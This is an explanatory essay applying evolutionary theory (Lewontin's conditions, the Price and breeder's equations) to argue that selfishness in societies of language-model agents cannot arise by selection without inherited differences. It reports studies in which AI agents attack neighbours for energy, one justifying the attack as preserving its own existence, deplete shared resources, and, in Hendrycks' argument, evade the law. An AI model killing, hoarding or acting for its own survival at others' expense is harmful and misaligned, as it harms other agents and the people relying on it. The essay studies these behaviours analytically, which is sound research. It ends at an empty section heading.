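# Why selection cannot explain selfishness in agent societies without heritable variation

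## What a society of language-model agents is, and what natural selection requires

A society of language-model agents is a computer simulation in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, controls each agent. The agent reads a text description of its surroundings and responds with an action, such as moving, gathering food, giving food away, attacking a neighbour or, in some simulations, producing offspring. Researchers build these societies to study how AI systems treat one another when no person directs each move.

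Agents sometimes treat one another badly. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of agents in a world without food, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. (Every percentage in that experiment is a multiple of one sixth, so the number of trials per model was probably small.) Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of human writing. They do not claim that selfishness spread by natural selection because agents that took what they could outlived the generous ones, though a reader who knows some biology might infer this. Darwinian language is common in this field. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which an agent stops running once it has used up its allowance of generated text, likens this to selection under scarcity.

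Whether the Darwinian explanation can be right depends on what differs between the agents and what passes from one to the next.

### How a simulated world runs

The core of an agent is the language model, a large network whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training sets the weights before the simulation begins, and in the usual design they stay fixed until it ends. The prompt, which is the text that the simulation program sends to the model, changes from step to step. If all agents share one model, anything that distinguishes one agent from another has to reach the model through the prompt.

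*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) gives a compact formal account. Write θ for the weights and h for everything that has happened to an agent so far. A function ψ cuts or summarises h into a text short enough for the model to read, and this text serves as the agent's memory. The model then generates a reply y one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the weights, on ψ(h) and on the tokens already written. Finally a parser ξ, a fixed piece of code, extracts a command from the reply:

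y ~ π_θ( · | ψ(h)),  a = ξ(y)

Here π_θ is the model's rule for assigning probabilities to replies, and a is the action that takes effect in the world. Two agents with the same θ and the same ψ(h) have the same probability of taking each action. They may still act differently, because each reply is drawn at random.

Masumori and Ikegami run this loop in a world of 30 by 30 squares, with up to 60 agents in the experiments on social behaviour. All the agents receive the same system prompt, a standing text that lists the rules and permitted actions without setting a goal.

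1. The program writes a further text for each agent with its own particulars: the food and neighbours in view, its energy, its age, its parent and descendants, any messages, and the notes it made in the last three steps.
2. The model reads both texts and returns a summary, some thoughts, a next action, optional orders to share energy or attack, a message, and a new note for its memory.
3. The program carries out the orders. Moving costs 2 units of energy and staying put costs 1, while a square with food yields 50. An attack kills a neighbour and transfers its energy to the attacker.
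4. The program removes agents that have run out of energy. An agent can spend 150 units to reproduce if the population is below the cap, and the program then adds a new agent to the grid.

When an agent dies in such a world, the program deletes its entry from the list of agents and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When an agent is born, the program adds an entry. The reproduction experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, and each newborn had the same weights and system prompt as its parent and every other agent on the grid. A designer can also leave out births, so that the population can only shrink.

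### What counts as selfish

From here on, selfish behaviour means behaviour that helps an agent gain resources or survive while leaving others worse off, whatever the agent's motive. This includes killing a neighbour for its energy but not eating food that nobody else could have reached. An observer can apply this definition using only the simulation's log.

Motive is much harder to establish. Before one of the attacks that Masumori and Ikegami recorded, the agent wrote that it had to act "to preserve my existence". The same weights and prompt produced both this apparent statement of motive and the attack, and the statement may or may not describe what led to the attack.

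Biologists use "selfish" in a third way. *War and peace*, an article on social interactions in infections, classifies behaviour by its effect on the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and the recipient. Behaviour is selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, and altruistic if the reverse is true. This classification does not depend on intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* makes this explicit for altruism, citing insects that presumably have no conscious thought.

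An act can be selfish in the everyday sense of taking resources without being selfish in the biologist's sense of helping the actor leave more descendants. In the trials without food, each of the two agents began with 20 units of energy. An attacker that seized all of its victim's energy would have at most 40, and reproducing required 150. The attack let it survive for some extra time steps, but not reproduce. A claim about natural selection therefore needs evidence that selfish agents leave more copies of themselves, not just that they end up richer or last longer.

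### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (inheritance). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three hold.

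He pointed out that the principles assume little. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so either Mendelian genes or culture would do, provided that offspring resemble their parents. AI agents could therefore undergo selection even though they lack DNA. The principles also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Designers of agent societies often adjust the food supply and speak of survival pressure, but hunger and frequent death are not necessary for selection and do not amount to it if nothing is inherited.

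Finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major illustrate the principles (Stratton, 2008, *The Evolution of Phenotypes*). In 1977 the rains failed. The birds ate the small seeds first, leaving mainly large, hard ones that finches with small beaks had trouble cracking. Of 186 birds with beaks 8.0 to 8.9 mm deep, 10 survived, compared with 43 of another 186 with beaks 10.0 to 10.9 mm deep. Average beak depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors.

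That rise came only from deaths, and Stratton is clear that it was not yet evolution, which required a change from one generation to the next. Such a change depended on whether the survivors' young would resemble them, and measurements from 1976 suggested that they would. Pairs of parents whose beaks averaged 1 mm deeper than those of other pairs had young with beaks about 0.78 mm deeper, a slope that biologists call the heritability of the trait. After the drought, the new generation averaged 9.70 mm, so 0.39 of the 0.53 mm gained among the survivors carried over. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant reported heritabilities of 0.5 to 0.9 for the body and beak traits they followed on the island.

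Lewontin's wording is imprecise in places, and Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrects it in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. One correction is that offspring must inherit the trait whose spread we want to explain, in our case selfishness, but need not inherit their parents' fitness. Suppose that tall individuals have more children and that height runs in families, but that height brings no advantage in the children's generation. Average height has then risen even though fitness is not heritable.

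The trait must also help cause the difference in reproduction. If tall individuals have more children by luck, the change is drift. If height is merely correlated with another, useful trait, selection acts on the useful trait and height changes along with it. Either could easily happen in an agent society. For example, a few agents that attack often might reproduce more because they happened to start next to the food.

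Writers differ on whether a change caused by deaths alone counts as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism, one of which dies of disease faster, over a period in which none reproduce, so the mix of types changes. He counts this as a fragment of natural selection and leaves it out of his final definition, but grants that where to draw the line is partly a matter of decision. Stratton applies the term "natural selection" to the finch deaths themselves, and *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* (2022) argues that units of selection need not be defined by heritability. "Survival filtering" is a safer name for a change in a population's makeup that comes from deaths alone. It can make a population more selfish on average if the agents already differ in selfishness, but it cannot create that difference.

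Godfrey-Smith points out that inheritance requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations, so copying need not be faithful. If every agent has the same weights and system prompt, a newborn agent is a perfect copy of its parent, but it resembles every other adult on the grid just as closely. By this comparative standard, no differences are inherited.

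### What could play the part of a gene

An explanation of agents' behavior by selection therefore has to identify something that varies between agents and whose variations are inherited. Researchers have used, or at least described, several such carriers.

Weights are the obvious candidate for a heritable trait, since they shape everything an agent does. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents under survival pressure, calls what training leaves in the model "genetic memory" and compares it to behaviour encoded in DNA. The comparison is reasonable as an account of where the behaviour comes from, but selection cannot act on weights that all agents share, just as it cannot act on a gene with only one variant. For weights to evolve, there must be a population of different models. *T-GADE* (2026) mentions one way to produce them, evolutionary model merging, which searches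 over the weights of existing models to construct a new one. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that copies itself from a genome written by a larger model. The first version copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

Prompts are easier to vary than weights. If each agent has its own instructions and successful agents pass theirs on with small changes, the instructions serve as a genome while the weights stay fixed. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, two methods that *T-GADE* reviews, evolve prompts, and Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for altering them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies the idea to a population of agents and suggests that its experiment could be seen as the cultural evolution of memes, ideas that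 spread by copying.

Agents can also pass on strategies as advice. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, summarised in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the top half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Because each newcomer writes a new text, researchers have to measure how closely it resembles the advisers' strategies. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), by contrast, language-model agents vote on a norm, which the program then broadcasts to all of them to condition their later decisions. The norm persists, and proposals compete in the vote, but a text that all agents read cannot make one agent's successors differ from another's. Selection among groups would require several groups, each with its own norm.

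An agent's memory can carry inherited traits only if the program passes it to a successor. In a simulation, an agent's notes may disappear when the agent does. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which a successor receives its predecessor's stored memory, including what the predecessor acquired while running. The paper calls this Lamarckian, after the idea that parents pass on characteristics they acquired during life. Selection can still act on such systems, because Lewontin's principles do not specify a mechanism and Godfrey-Smith expressly allows variation that is not random.

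Finally, a user's choice of model may be what spreads. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who differ in their preferred model and the general direction they give it, such as selfish or collective. Less successful users imitate more successful ones. The pair of choices is the genotype, and it can take over the population without any agent having offspring.

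### The thesis and its limit

Natural selection cannot explain why agents are selfish in a society where every agent runs on the same weights and system prompt, and where a newborn receives nothing from its parent that other agents lack. The agents may still behave differently, because replies are sampled randomly and each agent has its own history. Agents that attack may live longer and even have more offspring, but those offspring will be no more inclined to attack than anyone else's. The selfishness must therefore come from the model's training, the wording of the prompt, or what the agents have encountered and recorded during the run. Stratton gives a parallel from human eyes. Genes cause people to have two eyes, but the heritability of that number is zero because it does not vary.

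The thesis covers only what happens inside a simulation of this kind. It leaves open whether selection acts on AI systems elsewhere, and a designer could introduce selection into a simulation through the carriers just described. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same three conditions to AI development as a whole, where companies build differing systems, base new versions on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. He expects an agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law to outperform one instructed never to break it, and therefore to spread. His argument concerns AI designs competing for adoption in the outside world, so a simulation that runs copies of a single fixed model does not test it. Selection of that sort could still have influenced which model was available to the researchers.

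## Why selection has no lasting effect without inherited differences

Selfish agents can have more offspring than restrained ones in every generation while the share of selfish agents stays the same. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, shows how by splitting the change in a population's average trait into a part due to who reproduces and a part due to offspring differing from their parents.

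### The Price equation

The equation usually appears in this form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The letter z stands for a trait's numerical value. For selfishness, z can be 1 for a selfish agent and 0 for a restrained one, so the average, z̄, is the share of selfish agents. The letter w stands for fitness, here the number of offspring an agent leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. Δz̄ is the change in the share of selfish agents from one generation to the next.

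Cov(w, z), which we can call the selection term, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It equals the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if selfish agents leave more offspring than restrained ones, and negative if they leave fewer.

E(w Δz) is the transmission term. For each parent, Δz is the average trait of its offspring minus its own trait. We multiply this by the parent's number of offspring and average over all parents. A parent with few offspring therefore contributes little to the term, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out.

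The derivation takes only a few lines in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let q be the fraction of the parent generation that belongs to a given type, and let q′ = q w/w̄ be the fraction of the offspring generation that descends from that type. Let z′ be the average trait among those descendants. Then, summing over types,

Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z)

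The sum containing q′ − q equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, and the sum containing z′ − z equals E(w Δz)/w̄. Multiplying through by w̄ gives the equation above.

In this derivation, q′ for the selfish type is the fraction of newborns that have selfish parents, whether or not the newborns are selfish themselves. If selfish agents reproduce more, this fraction can rise a great deal without the new generation being any more selfish.

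The Price equation holds for any two populations that can be linked by descent, and critics have objected to this. Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes at length, call it a tautology that can mislead people into believing they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. The critics' warning is fair for agent societies. The selection term may be positive because selfishness helped agents to reproduce or because a few selfish agents were lucky, and the calculation is the same in both cases. The equation also cannot be used to predict another generation without rules for fitness and inheritance.

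### Twenty agents

Suppose a society has 20 agents that all run on the same model. When an agent enters, the model writes it a one-line strategy, which stays in its prompt for life. Ten of the founders have a selfish strategy and ten a restrained one. The selfish agents leave an average of 1.2 offspring each and the restrained agents 0.8, after which the program removes all the parents. The next generation has 12 newborns with selfish parents and 8 with restrained parents.

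Average fitness is 1, so no division is needed. The average of w times z is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the selection term is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Its effect on the next generation depends on how the newborns get their strategies.

If each newborn copies its parent's strategy word for word, Δz is zero for every parent, and so is the transmission term. The share of selfish agents rises from 0.5 to 0.6. *The Price equation program* (2018) treats this as a common application of the equation, in which a trait is scored 0 or 1, offspring have the same type as their parents, and the covariance alone gives the change in frequency.

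Now suppose the program tosses a coin for each newborn. On heads the newborn copies its parent's strategy, and on tails the model writes a new one, which is selfish half the time. Of the 12 newborns with selfish parents, we expect 6 to copy a selfish strategy and 3 more to receive a new one that is selfish. Of the 8 with restrained parents, we expect 2 to be selfish. The expected share of selfish offspring is therefore 0.75 for selfish parents and 0.25 for restrained parents, so the slope of offspring on parents is 0.5. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05, and the new share of selfish agents is 0.55.

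In the final case, the model writes a new strategy for every newborn. Each newborn is selfish with probability one half, regardless of its parent's strategy. The transmission term is now 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, which exactly cancels the selection term.

| Source of a newborn's strategy | Selfish newborns, of 12 with selfish parents | Selfish newborns, of 8 with restrained parents | Selection term | Transmission term | New share |
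|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the parent's | 12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss: copy or new | 9 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| New from the same model | 6 | 4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

These figures are expected values, and the results of a single run would vary around them. The selfish agents reproduce equally well in all three rows, so someone who recorded only births and deaths could not tell the rows apart.

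The selection term can be zero. If all 20 agents have the same strategy, some may still have more offspring than others, but z does not vary, so its covariance with fitness is zero. Frank writes this covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, so it is zero when the variance is zero. If the program picks parents by lottery, the covariance is also zero on average, although in any one run it will be somewhat above or below zero by chance.

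Whether the agents in a simulation count as identical depends on what the researcher scores. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, all agents share the same weights and system prompt. A researcher who scores what the agents did will find differences, because some attacked and others did not, and the attackers may well have had more offspring. But those offspring inherit no extra tendency to attack, so the transmission term cancels any gain. A researcher who scores how strongly each agent is disposed to attack in a given situation will find no differences, so the covariance is zero. Both methods give zero response to selection.

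### When the average rises anyway

The cancellation in the table is exact because half of the founders were selfish, which matches the rate at which the model writes selfish strategies. Suppose instead that the model writes selfish strategies 70% of the time, but by chance only 10 of the 20 founders got one. If every newborn receives a new strategy, the expected share of selfish agents in the next generation is 70%.

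Selection causes none of this rise of 0.2, even though the Price equation splits it into a selection term of 0.1 and a transmission term of 0.1. If we reverse the advantage, so that restrained agents leave 1.2 offspring and selfish agents 0.8, the selection term becomes −0.1 and the transmission term becomes 0.3. The share still ends at 0.7 because it depends only on what the model tends to write.

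A positive selection term alongside a rising average therefore does not show that selection raised the average. Frank stresses that the transmission term includes everything the selection term leaves out, such as lightning strikes and new food sources. In an agent society, it would also include the effect of a crowded grid that makes every newborn more aggressive than its parent. To credit selection with the rise, one has to show that the outcome would have been different if reproduction had favoured other agents.

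### Many generations

Inheritance also determines whether the effects of selection build up. Suppose selfish agents keep their advantage of three offspring to two. If every newborn copies its parent's strategy, the expected share of selfish agents rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 over the first three generations, and reaches 0.98 after ten. If every newborn gets a new strategy instead, the expected share stays at 0.50.

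With the coin toss, the share of selfish agents climbs to about 0.59 and stops there, because at that point newly written strategies lower it each generation by as much as reproduction raises it. If the selfish agents then lost their advantage, the share would move halfway back to 0.50 each generation. Under full copying, it would stay near 0.98 even without the advantage, apart from chance.

Selection still occurs in the society where every newborn gets a new strategy. Philosophers use the term in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. In the focused sense, selection is only the process by which some variants leave more offspring than others, which corresponds to the covariance in the Price equation. In the capacious sense, it is the whole cycle, including inheritance, that Lewontin's conditions describe. The encyclopedia reports Okasha's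 view that a population in which transmission exactly offsets selection undergoes natural selection even though it does not evolve. On that usage, selection favours selfish agents in all three rows of the table. But it cannot explain why later generations are selfish when newborns' strategies come afresh from the model, because those generations would have been just as selfish without it.

### The breeder's equation

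Plant and animal breeders use a shorter formula:

R = h² S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, minus the average of the whole parent generation. In the example, S is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The heritability, h², is here the slope when the offspring's trait is regressed on their single parent's. The response to selection, R, is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Slopes of 1, 0.5 and 0 give responses of 0.1, 0.05 and 0, as in the table.

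The formula follows from the Price equation if we add an assumption about inheritance. Suppose the offspring of a parent with trait z have an average trait of z̄ + h²(z − z̄), so on average they keep a fraction h² of their parent's distance from the population average. Then Δz is −(1 − h²)(z − z̄), and the transmission term is −(1 − h²) Cov(w, z). Adding the selection term, Cov(w, z), leaves h² Cov(w, z). Dividing by w̄ gives h²S, because S = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

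The Daphne Major finches allow a rough check of the formula. It predicts that 0.41 mm of the increase in average beak depth during the drought would carry over to the next generation, and 0.39 mm did.

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) relies on the same separation between S and R. Selection acts on traits within a generation, and researchers can measure it without knowing how the traits are inherited. The response appears in the next generation and depends on inheritance. According to Frank, much modern work in quantitative genetics can be traced through this article. For agents, a log showing that attackers outlived or outbred their neighbours is evidence about S, but not about R unless someone has also compared offspring with their parents.

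The breeder's equation assumes that no shift affects all newborns alike, and it can mislead when that assumption fails. In the example where the model writes selfish strategies 70% of the time, the equation correctly gives a response to selection of zero, but it leaves out the 0.2 rise in the average.

Okasha identified a subtler failure. Even if selfish agents have more offspring and offspring tend to resemble their parents, there may be no response to selection, because the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. Suppose that five of the ten selfish agents raid constantly and leave 1.6 offspring each, while the other five leave 0.8 each. The raiders' records grow so long that the program cuts off the strategy line before passing them on, so the model has to write a new one for each of their 8 newborns. The other selfish agents' 4 newborns copy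 their parents in full. The restrained agents' 8 newborns copy or start afresh on a coin toss, as before.

Selfish agents still leave 1.2 offspring on average, and the slope of offspring on parents, counting each parent once, is still 0.5, so the breeder's equation predicts a selfish share of 0.55. But the expected number of selfish newborns is 10 out of 20, a share of 0.5, with 4 born to the raiders, 4 to the other selfish agents and 2 to the restrained agents. Okasha's remedy is to require a positive covariance between a parent's number of offspring and the average trait of those offspring, and in this society that covariance is zero.

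### Survival filtering

Many agent societies have no births, but their makeup can still change. Suppose a society again starts with ten selfish and ten restrained agents. If five restrained agents starve and none are born, selfish agents make up 10 of the remaining 15, so their share rises from 0.50 to 0.67 even though no agent inherited anything. Someone could argue from this that selection can explain the selfishness without inheritance.

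The objection has respectable support. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) reports that Price himself thought selection was distinct from reproduction and heredity and could apply to collections of inanimate objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Papale's (2021) attempt to restate Lewontin's principles without reproduction.

The Price equation also covers this case if we treat each survivor as its own descendant. Fitness is then 1 for an agent that survives and 0 for one that dies. Average fitness is 0.75 and the covariance is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives the rise of 0.167. The transmission term is zero if no survivor changes its behavior.

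That proviso plays the role that inheritance played in the earlier example. Suppose that the agents have no fixed strategies, and that each acts selfishly with probability one half at every step, because they all sample from the same model in similar circumstances. Ten of the 20 agents act selfishly at one step, and five of the others die. At the next step the 15 survivors sample again, and we expect 7.5 of them to act selfishly. The transmission term is −0.125, which cancels the covariance. The agents that died had just acted with restraint, but they were no more likely than the survivors to do so in future.

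This cancellation is easy to miss because an agent's record persists even when its tendency does not. Ten of the 15 survivors have a selfish act in their log, so a researcher who labels agents by their past conduct will report a selfish share of 0.67. That figure accurately describes what the survivors have done, but it gives no reason to expect more than half of them to act selfishly at the next step.

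Conduct can also partly persist. An agent that attacked may have written in its memory that attacking worked, and reading the note may make it more likely to attack again. If the deaths stop and half of each agent's difference from the average carries over from one step to the next, the share falls from 0.67 to 0.58 after one step and 0.54 after two. Strategies that stay in the prompt for life would preserve the whole gain. Filtering is therefore a serious possibility in societies whose agents have lasting roles or memories, even if they all share the same weights.

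Having five fewer agents to feed may also leave more food for each survivor. If hunger caused the selfish behavior, the same model may then attack less often.

Filtering can have a lasting effect if new agents keep entering the population. For example, one selfish and one restrained agent might enter at each step, with strategies that come from the model rather than from a parent. If selfish agents live for 20 steps and restrained agents for 10, the population settles at 20 selfish and 10 restrained agents. The selfish share stays at 0.67 for as long as the difference in lifespan continues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earnshaw-White (2012) described a similar population, in which offspring do not inherit their parents' traits but differences in survival still lead to a stable equilibrium.

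Selfishness can therefore stay above its starting level without inheritance if selfish agents live longer. The effect is limited, because half of the newborns are still selfish at every step, however long the simulation runs. If the difference in lifespan disappeared, the selfish share would return to 0.50 as the older agents died. Filtering also cannot produce an agent more selfish than any that the model and its prompts already supply, whereas selection with inheritance can, because later generations inherit earlier changes and can add to them.

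### What selection explains about a single agent

So far the question has been why selfish agents are common. A reader of a simulation's log may instead want to know why one particular agent killed its neighbour. Philosophers of biology have argued for four decades about whether natural selection can ever explain such facts about individuals.

Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any given child does, since the child could already read that well before being admitted. To explain that, we would have to look at how the child learned to read. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of individuals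 with a certain trait, while inheritance and development explain why each individual has it. Philosophers call this the Negative View.

Karen Neander replied in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) and later papers that the classroom is a poor model, because evolution builds traits up over many rounds of reproduction. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* presents her argument using a species in which each organism has one parent, which is also how agents usually reproduce. The ancestors have genes A1, B1 and C1. A mutation turns A1 into A2, and selection spreads A2 to the entire population before B1 mutates into B2. B2 and then C2 spread in the same way, until every organism has all three new genes, which together produce some trait. An organism's development helps explain why it has the trait, and so does its inheritance of the genes from its parent. Neander holds that selection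 in earlier generations is also part of the explanation, because spreading A2 made B2 much more likely to arise in an organism that already had A2.

Sober's defenders answer that this changes the question. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, states Sober's question as why this organism has the trait rather than this same organism lacking it. Suppose that selection favours one parent, which has a daughter with the trait, and that if it had favoured the other parent, a different daughter without the trait would have been born. Selection explains why the first daughter exists and the second does not. On Sober's view, it does not explain why the first daughter has the trait, because in the alternative history she was never born. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012) quotes his example of a sweet tooth, which explains why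 the waiter puts a dessert in front of him but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

The dispute then depends largely on what counts as the same individual. Sober's argument seems to require that an organism could not have had different parents, an assumption philosophers call origin essentialism. Critics treated this as a weakness only in his position, but Helgeson argues that they need an assumption about identity too. Anyone who says that this organism would have lacked the trait under different selection has to say what makes the organism in that other history the same one. He suggests that some critics may have been asking why the organism has the trait, not why it has the trait rather than lacking it, in which case they and Sober do not contradict each other.

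Birch argues that Sober's side uses a faulty test of explanatory relevance, and that a better test allows selection to help explain individual traits. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober and thinks that critics like Birch misunderstand how contrastive explanations work. Helgeson's suggestion is the most useful for agent societies because it has the person asking state the contrast first.

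The disagreement between Sober and Neander doesn't arise in a society without births. Witteveen notes that the critics' case depends on reproduction creating new individuals, but here, as in the classroom example, the survivors all existed before the deaths. If a selfish agent outlives a restrained one, its survival explains why it is in the final population, but its selfishness came earlier, from the model, the prompt or its own history.

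The two philosophers also agree about a society with births in which every newborn gets its strategy afresh from the same model. Neander explains an individual's traits by what it inherited, and explains that inheritance by selection among its ancestors. This explanation fails here because the newborn doesn't inherit its strategy, so it would have been just as likely to be selfish if its parent had been restrained. The parent's success explains why the newborn exists, but on either philosopher's view it doesn't explain why the newborn is selfish.

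Neander's and Sober's views differ when agents inherit instructions. For example, an agent's prompt might contain three lines that together lead it to hoard food. Each line arose by a small copying change, then spread because the agents carrying it reproduced more. On Neander's view, the selection that spread the earlier lines is part of why this agent hoards. On Sober's view, the agent hoards because it inherited those lines and the model responds to them as it does, while selection explains why the society now consists of hoarders.

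In software, the answer to the puzzle about identity depends on what an agent's name refers to. A simulation might keep its agents in numbered slots, so that slot 14 would have held a newborn whichever parent had reproduced. If "agent 14" means whatever occupies slot 14, then different selection could have made agent 14 restrained, and selection helps to explain why it is selfish rather than restrained. If the name refers to the offspring of a particular parent, Sober's argument applies again. The program runs identically under either description, so no experiment could show which is correct.

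Selection can also affect an individual through its surroundings. Witteveen discusses a scenario from Lewens (2001) in which an organism develops a trait only if enough of its neighbours have some particular trait, and selection keeps the number of such neighbours high. He classifies this as a developmental explanation with selection as one component, so he does not see it as a threat to Sober's position. Language-model agents fit the scenario well because their prompts describe their neighbours. If survival filtering left an agent with a restrained strategy surrounded by attackers, the agent might read about them in its prompt and start attacking. Filtering would then help to explain its conduct.

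## How to check whether a given society can undergo selection

Six questions are enough to test a claim that agents in a simulation evolved to be selfish.

1. Are agents born or copied during the run?
2. What does a newborn receive?
3. Do agents differ in anything they pass on?
4. Does that difference change how selfishly they act?
5. Does acting selfishly change how many copies an agent leaves?
6. Does the run last for enough generations?

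The easiest checks come first. A description of the program is usually enough to answer the questions up to and including whether agents differ in something heritable. Finding out whether that difference affects conduct takes an experiment or a large log, and counting copies and generations takes a record of who descended from whom. If the answer to any question before the last is no, selection cannot have made the agents more selfish from one generation to the next, although deaths may still have changed which agents remain (survival filtering). If the only thing missing is enough generations, selection may have begun, but its effect would be hard to tell from chance.

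### Are agents born or copied during the run?

Copying includes more than simulated birth. If the program restarts a dead agent with a successful agent's prompt, the successful agent is the new agent's parent, but an agent added from a standard template has no parent.

GovSim, a test of whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it, has no births. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishing version in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the program reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each catch 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock. Two other versions, with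 sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

A run lasts at most 12 months. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Agents running on Llama-3-8B emptied the stock in the first month, so they collected an average of 20 units each, exactly a fifth of a full stock.

The 53.3% survival rate that Piatti and colleagues report is the share of runs in which the resource lasted, not the share of agents that lived. No agent in GovSim dies or reproduces, so even survival filtering is impossible. The agents also start out alike, since all five receive identical instructions and, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes, are instances of one model. In the original study, the model always chose its most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness, so differences between agents come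 mainly from their individual histories.

One GovSim experiment resembles a standard test in evolutionary biology, in which a rare selfish type enters a cooperative population and either spreads or disappears. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable fishing. The researchers then added a fifth, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the agents' gains became much less equal. This is good evidence that the cooperation was fragile, but the experiment cannot show selfishness spreading by selection, because a newcomer that catches more than everyone else is still one agent out of five when the run ends. In one example from Piatti and colleagues, the newcomer cut its catch after talking with the others, which is a change within one agent's life.

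Researchers still build on GovSim, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). In a much longer study, *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with lasting memories on the open internet for about twelve weeks and report that the agents became distinct individuals. Those differences are variation, but no type can become more common by reproducing as long as the same six agents persist and nothing copies them.

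### What does a newborn receive?

Besides weights and a system prompt, a newborn agent may receive its own line of text, its parent's notes, some of its parent's energy, and a particular place on the grid.

Masumori and Ikegami give every newborn the same weights and system prompt as every other agent. They do not report that newborns inherit their parents' notes. Such inheritance would matter because an inherited note could last much longer than the three steps for which agents keep notes. In the paper's sample prompt, the three notes largely repeat one another because the agent kept rewriting the same one.

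Offspring could behave like their parents because they inherit energy and location, which is easy to overlook. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) used a version of Sugarscape, a grid world from the 1990s in which agents gather sugar to stay alive. Each newborn appears in a cell next to its parent with half of the parent's sugar. Agents with nobody in view almost never attacked, while those with one neighbour in view attacked in about 8% of decisions. A newborn in a crowded area might therefore be as aggressive as its parent only because both live there, and the resemblance would fade once they moved apart. A researcher who finds that aggressive parents have aggressive offspring has to rule out the effects of inherited energy and location before calling the aggression heritable.

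Texts that stay in the world after their author dies can also reach a newborn. *TerraLingua* (2026), a world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, lets agents leave written notes, called artifacts, on the grid. Any agent that enters a note's cell can read it, but on average a note reached 40.6% of the agents in its own community and 6.0% of outsiders. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the analysis used exchanges of notes, along with parent-child links, to assign agents to communities. Still, if families mostly read their own notes, the notes could carry inherited differences.

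*You Only Align Once* (2026) describes another version of Sugarscape in which the program writes a report on each agent's life when the agent dies of hunger or old age. Such a report would count as inheritance only if a newborn received it. The program also scores each agent's identity on a scale from self-interest to cooperation and lowers the score after an exploitative encounter. These encounters can make a population more self-interested without any births.

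### Do agents differ in anything they pass on?

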